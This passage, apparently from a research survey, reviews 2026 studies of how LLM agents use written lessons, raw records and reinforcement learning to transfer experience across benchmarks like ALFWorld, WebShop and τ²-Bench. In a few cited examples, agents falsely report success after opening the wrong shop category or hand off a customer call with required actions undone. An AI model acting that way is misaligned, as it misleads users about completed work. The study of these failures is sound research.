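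Drug trials deal with the same problem by giving some patients a placebo, because patients who take a pill may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent that had no lessons at all. The higher success rate they found shows that adding the lesson block helped, but not that the agent learned anything from the lessons.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may respond to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text or its style. The instructions around the lessons may also matter, since having to discuss each lesson before acting could make the agent reason more carefully even if the lessons are meaningless. Testing this conjecture would require changing the instructions and the lessons separately.

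Lessons can also affect individual tasks without changing the overall success rate. If they help on ten tasks and hurt on ten others, replacing them with filler leaves the total the same. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behavior, but their main results measure success, which doesn't show whether the lessons had no effect or helped and hurt equally.

### Vague or misleading lessons

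Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why lessons have so little effect, the first being the quality of the lessons. They examined WebArena tasks that the agent solved without lessons but failed with them. With the two Qwen models, the agent drifted from the user's request toward the lesson's topic in 61% to 87% of these failures, depending on the model and site. In other cases, it assumed that a page worked as the lesson described, or drew a conclusion without checking.

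One user asked how much money to expect back for an order canceled in 2022, including shipping. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson in its reasoning, followed it, and reported $2,126.32 from the list of orders. Without lessons, the agent opened the details of a different order and gave the correct answer, $365.42. Cases like this show that agents don't simply ignore lessons, and make it more likely that the lessons' good and bad effects partly cancel out.

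Specific lessons can work better than general ones. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps that an agent controls by writing Python code. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 test tasks without lessons, 82.7% with 12 general rules, and 89.3% with 191 more specific lessons. Of those 191, 144 came from a single observation each, and a summary would probably have left them out as unimportant. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also favors specific lessons, because it found that broad ones did more harm when agents applied them outside their proper scope.

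Jayaram and colleagues did not use filler, so part of the gain could come from having more text in the prompt. But in one of their failures, the agent did act on a lesson's exact content. The lesson was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. It had solved this task without the lesson, and it solved it again after the researchers changed the lesson to requesting pages until one came back empty.

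Agents also depend on their notes when the notes contain facts about the current task. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studied agents trained with reinforcement learning to save their progress in files. Erasing the files' content partway through a task lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing it with notes from another task lowered it by 11.5 points. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), made-up facts in a summary of the task led the agent to look up more information in all 20 test runs. Unlike lessons, these notes cover one unfinished task, but the results show that agents can use condensed text.

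### Lessons far from the decision

The second cause that Zhao and colleagues propose is a bias toward local context. As an episode goes on, the agent's latest actions and observations may influence it more than advice at the start of the prompt. They estimated this influence in ExpeL for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They divided the prompt into instructions, lessons, past records and the record of the current episode, and gave each part $r$ a score:

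$$s_r=\frac{1}{|T_r|}\sum_{i\in T_r}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert_2$$

$T_r$ is the set of tokens in that part, $x_i$ is the list of numbers representing token $i$ inside the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the model's output. A low score means that small changes to those tokens would hardly affect the output. The lessons consistently had low scores, the past records had moderate scores, and the current episode dominated the model's later layers.

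However, Zhao and colleagues calculated the scores just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had sent the agent to the right desk at the start, its effect would already be part of the current record by then. The scores are evidence of a bias at the end of an episode, but they don't rule out that the lessons had an influence earlier.

If distance is the problem, lessons should help more when they arrive at the moment of a decision. The same group tested this in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent could ask for lessons at any step instead of receiving them all at the start. In one comparison, it asked as usual but received nothing. In another, it received lessons at random steps, about as often as it would have asked for them. These are the success rates with ReasoningBank:

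| | Lessons on request | Empty replies | Lessons at random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4% | 71.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7% | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 45.3% | 43.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8% | 86.6% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.3% | 50.9% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HotpotQA | 55.0% | 53.0% | 52.0% |

Removing the content of the lessons lowered every score, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The agents therefore seem to have made some use of the lessons they asked for, although the smaller differences could be due to chance. In five of the six comparisons, giving real lessons at random steps led to lower scores than giving empty replies, so giving a lesson at the wrong time may be worse than giving none.

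In this setup, stronger models often didn't request lessons. Qwen3-32B requested them 2.17 times per ALFWorld task, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 requests in all three environments, so the content of the lessons can't have contributed to GPT-5.2's scores.

### Tasks the model can already do

Zhao and colleagues' third explanation is that some tasks leave little for experience to add. They tested ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, using 100 questions from each. With intact experience, the agent correctly answered 62% of the first set and 48% of the second. When they damaged the lessons in various ways, it answered 63% to 65% and 44% to 47% correctly. When they damaged the records, it answered 63% to 65% and 43% to 47% correctly.

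This supports the claim that the model relied on what it already knew. But prior knowledge makes records and lessons equally unimportant, so it cannot explain why damaging the records mattered so much more than damaging the lessons in ALFWorld. At most, it explains why that difference disappears on some benchmarks.

### Comparing lessons and records directly

Other researchers have given one agent lessons and another raw records, and compared their scores. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on six coding benchmarks. For each benchmark, the agent could use experience only from the other five, which tested transfer between different kinds of programming work. The table also includes the Gaia2 phone tasks of Allard and colleagues. In both studies, the agent was given the experience in its context.

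| | No experience | Raw records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 53.4% | 56.0% |
| Gaia2, GPT-5-mini | 48.3% | 46.4% | 56.1% |

Lessons did better in both cases, as they did in the Sokoban games of Dong and colleagues. The coding figures count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. They work out to about 275 solved tasks out of 491 with lessons, 262 with records and 257 without experience. The lead of 13 tasks over records is modest, and the system also searched for lessons and records differently. It chose records by comparing task descriptions, but for lessons it had the model write a plan and then searched with the plan.

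Kim and colleagues found that lessons mainly passed on working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing a change afterward. Advice about algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Records sometimes led the agent to copy commands that didn't work in the new environment. Lessons also failed at times, for example when a reminder to test code made the agent too confident in its superficial checks.

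Raw records worked clearly better than written summaries in an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a coding agent improved the harness of a text classifier. The median accuracy of the agent's new versions was 34.6% when it saw only the code and scores of earlier versions, 34.9% when it also saw summaries written by a model, and 50.0% when it had access to the full records. This agent was diagnosing failures, and it could search the logs without reading all of them. Asawa and colleagues also found that keeping the full history often worked better than notes or a playbook.

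### Why the results differ

The damage experiments measure how strongly an agent depends on a text, while the direct comparisons measure which text leads to better results. Both findings can be true, because an agent that copies its records closely will do well when they fit the task and badly when they don't. That still leaves open whether written lessons or the raw record would be the better choice for a given task.

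Zhao and colleagues tested whether model size matters, since a small model might struggle to turn general advice into actions. They ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models succeeded more often, but at every size damage to records mattered more than damage to lessons. The Sokoban result shows that smaller models can benefit from lessons too. However, a model's ability affects how many lessons it can handle. In the tests by Jayaram and colleagues, the weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% of tasks without lessons, 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones.

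Limited context explains only part of the advantage of lessons. Allard and colleagues varied the number of past episodes, and lessons still did better than raw records at similar context lengths. With 40 episodes, lessons were 23.8 points ahead on tasks that involve finding information, but the records were long enough to make the model less reliable. The test used one model and one environment. ExpeL avoids this length problem by giving its agent only two similar successful records in ALFWorld, which may be one reason why records work well there.

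Lessons may also work better when an environment has rules that fit in a sentence. In Frozen Lake, the lesson "H marks a hole" replaces many records of falling in. ALFWorld has no hidden rule like this, and an example shows the agent which commands to use and in what order. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied how easy the rules were to state while keeping everything else the same. Even when a rule is easy to state, the agent has to find it. In the grid puzzles of Lenton and colleagues, each rule could be written as a program, yet stored examples helped Qwen3.5-9B more than its own notes did.

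Training widened lessons' existing lead over raw records on Sokoban from 7.3 to 13.6 points. Dong and colleagues did not test a teacher with filler in its context instead of lessons. If the student improved just as much with that teacher, the content of the lessons could not explain the improvement.

The distance between the old task and the new one may explain more than any of these. ExpeL looks for successful records of similar tasks in the same environment, where copying the steps is often a good strategy. Kim and colleagues took records from other benchmarks, where the same commands might fail. Distance could also explain the disagreement about how specific a lesson should be. Jayaram and colleagues tested new tasks in the same apps, so details about an app remained useful. On three benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that general lessons from other kinds of work did slightly better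 than specific ones, 53.4% to 52.3%. But this too is a conjecture, since none of these studies took records and lessons from the same episodes and compared them at several distances.

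## Do lessons from failed attempts help with unseen tasks?

An agent new to a kind of work will fail often, so many of its early lessons have to come from failures. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao and colleagues, who also ran the damage experiments, tested how far these lessons transfer. They had the agent retry the tasks it had failed, to measure repair, and attempt held-out tasks, to measure transfer.

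### Learning from failure alone

The agent starts with no lessons and works through a series of tasks. An official checker decides which attempts failed, and after each failure a model writes lessons from the raw record. Neither the agent nor the model that writes the lessons sees the checker's verdicts or knows that the lessons come only from failures.

Zhao and colleagues applied these conditions to ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons and retrieves them for similar tasks, and to two newer methods, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness.

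*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps everything the agent learns in one document of instructions. After a batch of tasks, a second model reads the raw records in small groups, looks for recurring mistakes, and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. A cap on the number of edits keeps each new version close to the last. The system tests the new version on validation tasks and adopts it only if the score rises. It also shows the second model the rejected edits so that the model can avoid proposing them again. The method learns from successes as well as failures. With it, GPT-5.5's success rate on held-out ALFWorld tasks rose from 83.6% to 95.5%.

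*Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to learn only from failures. After each failed attempt, the agent writes a candidate lesson with the evidence for it and the conditions in which it should apply. After a batch of tasks, a model compares the candidates with the guidance already in the harness and adds, merges, revises or skips each one. The guidance covers either all tasks or only one kind. With Claude Opus 4.6, the method raised the success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 62.9% to 73.0%.

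Both methods had therefore worked on new tasks, but with help that Zhao and colleagues removed. They withheld records of successful attempts from SkillOpt and the checker's reports from Evo-Harness. SkillOpt still had the advantage of validation scores, which the system used to accept or reject its edits, although the models never saw those scores.

The tests covered ten models, from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, in ALFWorld, WebShop, and corrected versions of τ²-Bench and WebArena. Each model had its own series of tasks that it had failed three times in a row without lessons. For ALFWorld, the target was 200 such tasks. At several points, the researchers froze the lessons and ran the agent on a fixed set of held-out tasks, including the 134 ALFWorld tasks in new rooms. To measure repair, they had the agent retry each failed task once, right after the update that drew on it.

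### Repair without transfer

The lessons helped agents solve some tasks they had failed, but rarely improved their scores on held-out tasks. On the four WebArena sites, agents using ReasoningBank solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they had previously failed, but most scored no higher on held-out tasks than they had at the start. The table shows some of the held-out results. WebShop scores include partial credit.

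| Method and model | Held-out tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-4B | WebArena forum | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena forum | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| ReasoningBank, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | WebArena shop administration | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| SkillOpt, GLM-5.1 | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-27B | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

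The last row is an exception. With SkillOpt, the method that still had validation scores, the same model repaired more ALFWorld tasks than Qwen3.5-4B did, but its held-out score fell.

More experience did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld series to 800 tasks for three models, again using only tasks each model had failed three times. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness got even worse on held-out tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt stopped improving, although both fixed some of their failures.

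The lessons helped more on the practiced tasks than on the held-out ones partly because of the experiment's design. The agent practiced on tasks it had always failed, so its score on them could hardly go down. The held-out tasks were an ordinary mix, many of which the agent could already solve, so a bad lesson could lower its score. A test on new tasks that the agent had also failed three times would show more directly whether the lessons help with unfamiliar difficulties.

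### How much of the repair is luck?

An agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail three attempts in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), so three failures don't prove that it can't do the task. If many such tasks got into the series, many retries would succeed regardless of the lessons. Repair rates on WebArena are low enough that luck could account for much of the effect.

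Zhao and colleagues compared retries with no lessons, with all the lessons, and with only the lessons that people had checked and found correct, across five combinations of model, method and environment. Keeping only the correct lessons modestly raised the repair rate in all five. Since the tasks were the same, at least some of the repair seems to depend on the lessons' content.

Another experiment shows more clearly how much luck can contribute. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) trains each lesson into an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, and then lets the agent retry. The agent answered 64 of 165 GAIA questions correctly on its first attempt. The method corrected 28 of the failures, while three attempts without lessons corrected 18. With six attempts, the agent without lessons solved as many questions as the agent with them. The lessons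 mostly saved attempts, since the agent with them averaged only 2.1 per question.

An agent can also fail by chance on tasks it usually solves. When Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) reran an agent without memory in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved. A small drop after learning may therefore be noise. On the WebArena forum, for example, the fall from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks out of 27 held-out tasks. The similar results across many models and environments are stronger evidence than any single drop.

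### Four errors in writing lessons

Zhao and colleagues had three annotators compare failed records with the lessons that came from them. They identified four kinds of error.

*False success* means recording as good practice something that contributed to the failure. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps searching ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The recorded lesson was that the orderly search was good practice and that the agent should finish one type of container before starting another.

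*Misattribution* means blaming the wrong cause or missing the real one. An agent had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" in an online shop. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" instead, decided that this was close enough and reported success. Its lesson was to confirm the current category by checking the labels on the page, which it had already done. It needed to check that the name matched the request exactly.

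*Distortion* occurs when an agent observes something correctly but leaves out a condition when it writes the lesson down. In WebShop, an agent has to click "Back to Search" before it can enter a new search. One agent discovered this but wrote that it must always click that button on a results page. If it followed this rule, it could never open a product.

*Harmful guidance* means turning a mistaken judgment into an instruction that causes further failures. After failing to fix a customer's phone in τ²-Bench, an agent wrote that it should hand the case to a human if the customer still couldn't find a setting after three explanations. In a later episode, the customer asked which buttons to press. The agent was about to explain how to switch on data roaming, but then cited the lesson and transferred the call with six required actions still undone. In another episode, the agent confused the customer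 by presenting internal function names as menu items, then gave that confusion as its reason for transferring the call. The researchers did not rerun these episodes without the lesson, so they cannot be sure the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

The table gives the percentage of reviewed updates with each error. An update can contain more than one.

| | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
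|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| ALFWorld: GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| τ²-Bench: Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
| τ²-Bench: Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 37.8 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
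| τ²-Bench: Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| τ²-Bench: GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer errors overall. On τ²-Bench, the misattribution rate was 53.2% for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank and 39.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness. About two-thirds of that difference comes from the change of method, since Qwen3.5-27B's rate with Evo-Harness was 44.2%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of false success than Qwen3.5-27B in that comparison.

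Hiding the checker's verdict probably made false success more common, because an agent that believes it has opened the right page has no reason to look for a mistake. These rates therefore apply to agents that must judge their own work, and could be lower where a failed test or error message reveals the failure.

### Explaining a failure

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can explain a failure, separately from whether they can act on the explanation. The researchers collected 1,821 episodes from six environments, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a set of text adventure games called Jericho. Two AI models annotated the mistakes, and human experts settled disagreements about the main ones. The model being tested has to say whether the attempt could have gone better, where it went wrong and why.

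Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 correctly said that an episode contained a mistake about 94% of the time, but every episode contained one, so always saying yes would have scored 100%. Each model got all three stages right in fewer than 30% of episodes. Both had the most trouble finding the cause. Even when told which steps to look at, Qwen3-32B chose the right type of mistake only 45.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 55.8%. Both models are old, but the error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that newer ones still have this problem.

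Huang and colleagues then gave agents a past failure to learn from and restarted them just before a point where they could make a similar mistake. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the error 48.5% of the time if the model had explained the earlier failure correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. A partly correct explanation could be worse than none, since by these figures agents avoided the error only about 21% of the time when the model had found the right steps but misunderstood the cause. This is a correlation, and some mistakes may be easier both to explain and to avoid.

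### True lessons that don't transfer

Removing wrong lessons may not be enough to improve held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the five comparisons with checked lessons, two of which used Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank and three GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness. With only correct lessons, the agents repaired more of their failures, but in four of the five comparisons their final held-out scores were no higher than those of an agent with no lessons.

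The researchers read the correct lessons and found that they were tied to particular steps and conditions of the original task. Such a lesson may help on a retry, but it depends on details of the attempt it came from. This is *overfitting to the episode*, similar to how a machine-learning model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data. The lesson about the lamp on desk 1, for example, was correct in that bedroom but wrong in the next.

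Huang and colleagues include two lessons from a Jericho detective game. One is specific to that game: go north from the chief's office and treat the restaurant as a deadly trap. The other, which is to examine any object that a character hands over and read any document the agent finds, could help in another game.

Overfitting may not be the only reason correct lessons failed to help, since a general lesson adds nothing if the agent ignores it or already follows it. Specific lessons can also do harm in a new game, as the Jericho results show. When Qwen3-32B learned from the same episode it was then tested on, all six learning methods scored higher than the plain agent (23.7% to 27.0%, against 23.2%). When it learned from a different game, all six scored lower (17.6% to 23.0%, against 23.9%), even though five of them still avoided the mistake the lesson addressed more often than before. This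 disadvantage largely disappeared when nine other episodes came between the lesson and the test.

Correct lessons can also cause failures in a familiar environment. Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. An AI judge attributed 70 of the failures to a wrong lesson and 41 to a correct lesson applied outside its scope. It found no link to any lesson in 171.

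Their remedy, a system called WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the attempt and to the raw record, which the agent can open if the lesson seems doubtful or leaves out a detail. For example, one lesson in ALFWorld stated that a lamp task is complete once the object is beside a lit lamp, but the original record showed otherwise. Across eight test sets, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked records. Much of the improvement came from crafting tasks with items absent from training, where the three scores were 56.3, 73.0 and 81.3. These lessons came from successes as well as failures, and the lesson writer had the outcome of each attempt.

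### What successful attempts add

Zhao and colleagues relaxed their conditions one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B. Learning from successful attempts improved held-out scores far more than anything else they tried. It gave the highest final score on all four WebArena sites with ReasoningBank and on WebShop with SkillOpt. Learning from a mix of successes and failures also helped, but generally less.

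Showing the lesson writer the checker's report brought only limited gains, even though the report can be very specific. In τ²-Bench, for example, it may list an address change the agent failed to make and give the correct address. Letting the agent return to the environment to investigate a failure also helped a little, but allowing 20 turns for this instead of 5 made only a modest difference.

The comparison between success and failure is seriously flawed because the successes came from tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts, while the failures came from tasks it had never solved. Lessons from easy tasks may transfer better because they cover routine steps that many held-out tasks also require. The result shows that agents learn more from tasks they can do than from tasks far beyond them, but it doesn't show how much more they learn from a success than from a failure on the same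 task.

*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. Zhang and Lin corrected failed attempts, then gave an agent working on a different task either the failed or the corrected version. They tested 100 pairs of tasks from the ThinkingBox benchmark. Compared with agents given neither version, agents given the full corrected record scored 25 points higher and those given the full failed record scored 19 points lower, a gap of 44 points between the two. When agents instead received a skill written from the attempt, the corrected version raised scores by 22 points and the failed version lowered them by 7. The evidence is weaker when related tasks are counted as one, and a second benchmark did not show a comparable benefit. Still, the ThinkingBox results suggest that a successful outcome is useful in itself, and that turning a failed record into a written lesson removes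 some of its harm.

Whether successes or failures help more may also depend on how an agent records them. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested memory for recognizing questions that have no answer. Condensed records worked best when they came only from successes, but with DeepSeek-V3.2, abstract principles worked best when they came only from failures. The result for condensed records fits Sarukkai and colleagues' decision to store only records of successful attempts.

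Lessons from failures can transfer under better conditions. On ScienceWorld and a set of crafting tasks, Lee and colleagues got higher scores from failed attempts alone than from successful ones alone, and the best scores from both. Their training tasks were an ordinary mix, so the failures may have been closer to what the agent could already do. The lesson writer also knew that the attempts had failed. But the failure lessons were riskier, and with them alone, the agent failed about 9% of the tasks it normally solved in each environment.

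Knowing the outcome mattered a great deal in the original Evo-Harness tests too. On a set of real software bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 63.7% without lessons, 61.7% with lessons when it judged its own attempts, and 67.3% with lessons when the environment reported only a pass or fail. Feedback helped less in the study by Zhao and colleagues, possibly because their practice tasks were much harder or their model was weaker. Wei and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed fewer bugs with lessons than without them, whichever of two models had maintained the lessons.

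Kansal and colleagues also report that learning from failures confirmed by a checker helped with unseen tasks. Adapters trained only on easier GAIA questions raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points. Three adapters from one group of office tasks raised success on another group from 75.0% to 87.5%. But their system normally loads an adapter only after the agent has failed, so these gains may come partly from having a second try.

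## Does training in one environment help in another?

A written lesson helps only if the agent records the right thing and later reads it when it is relevant. Reinforcement learning requires neither step. The agent attempts tasks, the environment scores the attempts, and training changes the model's weights to make actions from the better attempts more likely. The agent then uses the new weights in every later task, including in environments it has never seen, where the changes may help or hurt its performance.

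### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

Many of the experiments on this question use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The agent attempts the same task several times, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

$\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. The *advantage* $A_i$ is positive for attempts that did better than average and negative for those that did worse.

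Suppose an agent tries four times to buy a mug from a web shop and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx 1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.58$. If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of 0.58 and the failure $-1.73$, so the rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task, although a text-based method could still produce a written lesson about it.

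Training then increases the quantity

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

$G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. The clipping keeps each update small. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the successful attempt's probability beyond 1.2 times its original value brings no further gain. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes moving too far from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

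Every action in an attempt has the same advantage, so if the agent opened three wrong products before it found the mug, training reinforces those detours too. They become less likely only if they appear more often in the worse attempts.

### Five environments, tested in every combination

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent with GRPO in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. They used two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and eight attempts per task. The table shows the 7B model's average scores, with the training environment in bold. WebShop and BabyAI give graded scores, while the other three record only success or failure.

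| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 |
| ALFWorld | **92.00** | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | **88.79** | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 47.07 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 38.30 |
| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | **86.50** |

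The 7B model gained an average of about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.44 points in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.32 in the others.

Even the 3.44-point average gain may overstate the transfer. Fifteen of the 20 scores in unseen environments rose, but BabyAI accounts for more than 60% of the total improvement. Without it, the average gain is 1.65 points. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, so general improvements may show up more easily there. SearchQA scores barely changed regardless of the training environment, and ALFWorld scores fell slightly on average. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld's reply of "Nothing happens" gives little information to an agent new to the environment.

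Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training on easy WebShop tasks alone raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Much of the improvement may come from learning to operate the shop, since the agent can apply what it learns about searching, opening products and buying the right one to any request. Training on easy SearchQA questions raised the score on hard ones only from 10.4 to 21.1.

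Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterward, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

### Why search habits carried over and menu habits did not

The largest gain in an unseen environment was in WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's score by 18.48 points. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pastes the customer's whole request into the search bar, gets many irrelevant products and buys something from the wrong category. The agent trained on SearchQA searches for the key details and picks the relevant facts out of a long page. This habit helps in both environments, although one involves trivia and the other shopping.

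Agents did not develop this habit in every environment. On a SearchQA question, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and getting the same results, while the agent trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

Training in BabyAI did the most harm, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on BabyAI's list of valid actions, without which it no longer chose usable actions. This can't be the full explanation, because the same training nearly doubled the 3B model's WebShop score, from 15.30 to 28.36. However, the 3B model's ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. The harm from relying on a list may therefore depend on what the model could already do without one.

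### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in a second environment after the first, covering all 20 ordered pairs. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the agent scored 82.50 on TextCraft, compared with 80.88 for an agent trained on TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score fell only slightly, from 86.50 to 86.32.

This pair did better than most. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent scored lower in the second environment than an agent trained only there. Averaged over all pairs, its score was 2.3 points lower, so training elsewhere first did not generally help. The agents kept most of what they had learned first, losing an average of 2.0 points in the first environment. The largest loss was on TextCraft, where the score fell by more than nine points after training on SearchQA.

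Training in a second environment also did little to raise scores in the remaining three. Over the 20 pairs, agents scored 3.8 points higher than the untrained model in environments they had not trained in, compared with 3.44 points higher after training in one environment.

The order of training made a large difference in individual cases. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher on TextCraft and 10.00 points higher on ALFWorld than agents that trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues suggest that this order helps because it moves from an easier environment with detailed feedback to a harder one with very little. But on WebShop, the third unseen environment, the same order scored 10.65 points lower (33.71 against 44.36). A simpler explanation, which only partly fits the three results, is that agents are most influenced by the last environment they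 trained in, and that habits learned in BabyAI are harmful in some other environments. For example, training in BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.30 to 23.00.

Finally, Xi and colleagues trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. Both approaches produced similar scores, which were good overall. This result is useful to a developer who knows where an agent will work, but it doesn't measure transfer, because no environment was left out of training.

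### What makes a good training environment?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta asked in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* which kinds of training environment least harm performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and repeated each experiment three times. The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so they gave it some training before the experiments. One starting model had been trained briefly in WebShop. The one in the table below had also been trained on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and on records the model itself had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop.

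| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% | −3.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** | −2.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. Xi and colleagues found small gains, but the two studies measure different things. Here, the preparation had already covered three of the four environments, all but Sokoban, so most of these losses come from forgetting recently learned skills. With the starting model that had practiced only in WebShop, Sokoban scores rose very slightly after training in other environments, from 12.5% to 12.8% or 14.0%.

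Liu and colleagues found that two properties matched the ranking. One is how much text the agent has to read at each step, which ranged from 1,572 characters in ALFWorld to 3,114 in Sokoban. The other is how much planning a task requires, which they estimated from episode length, counting every failure as 50 steps. Sokoban and ScienceWorld score fairly high on both, while WebShop has long pages but short episodes. Realism did not predict the ranking, since training in Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, harmed performance in other environments less than training in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

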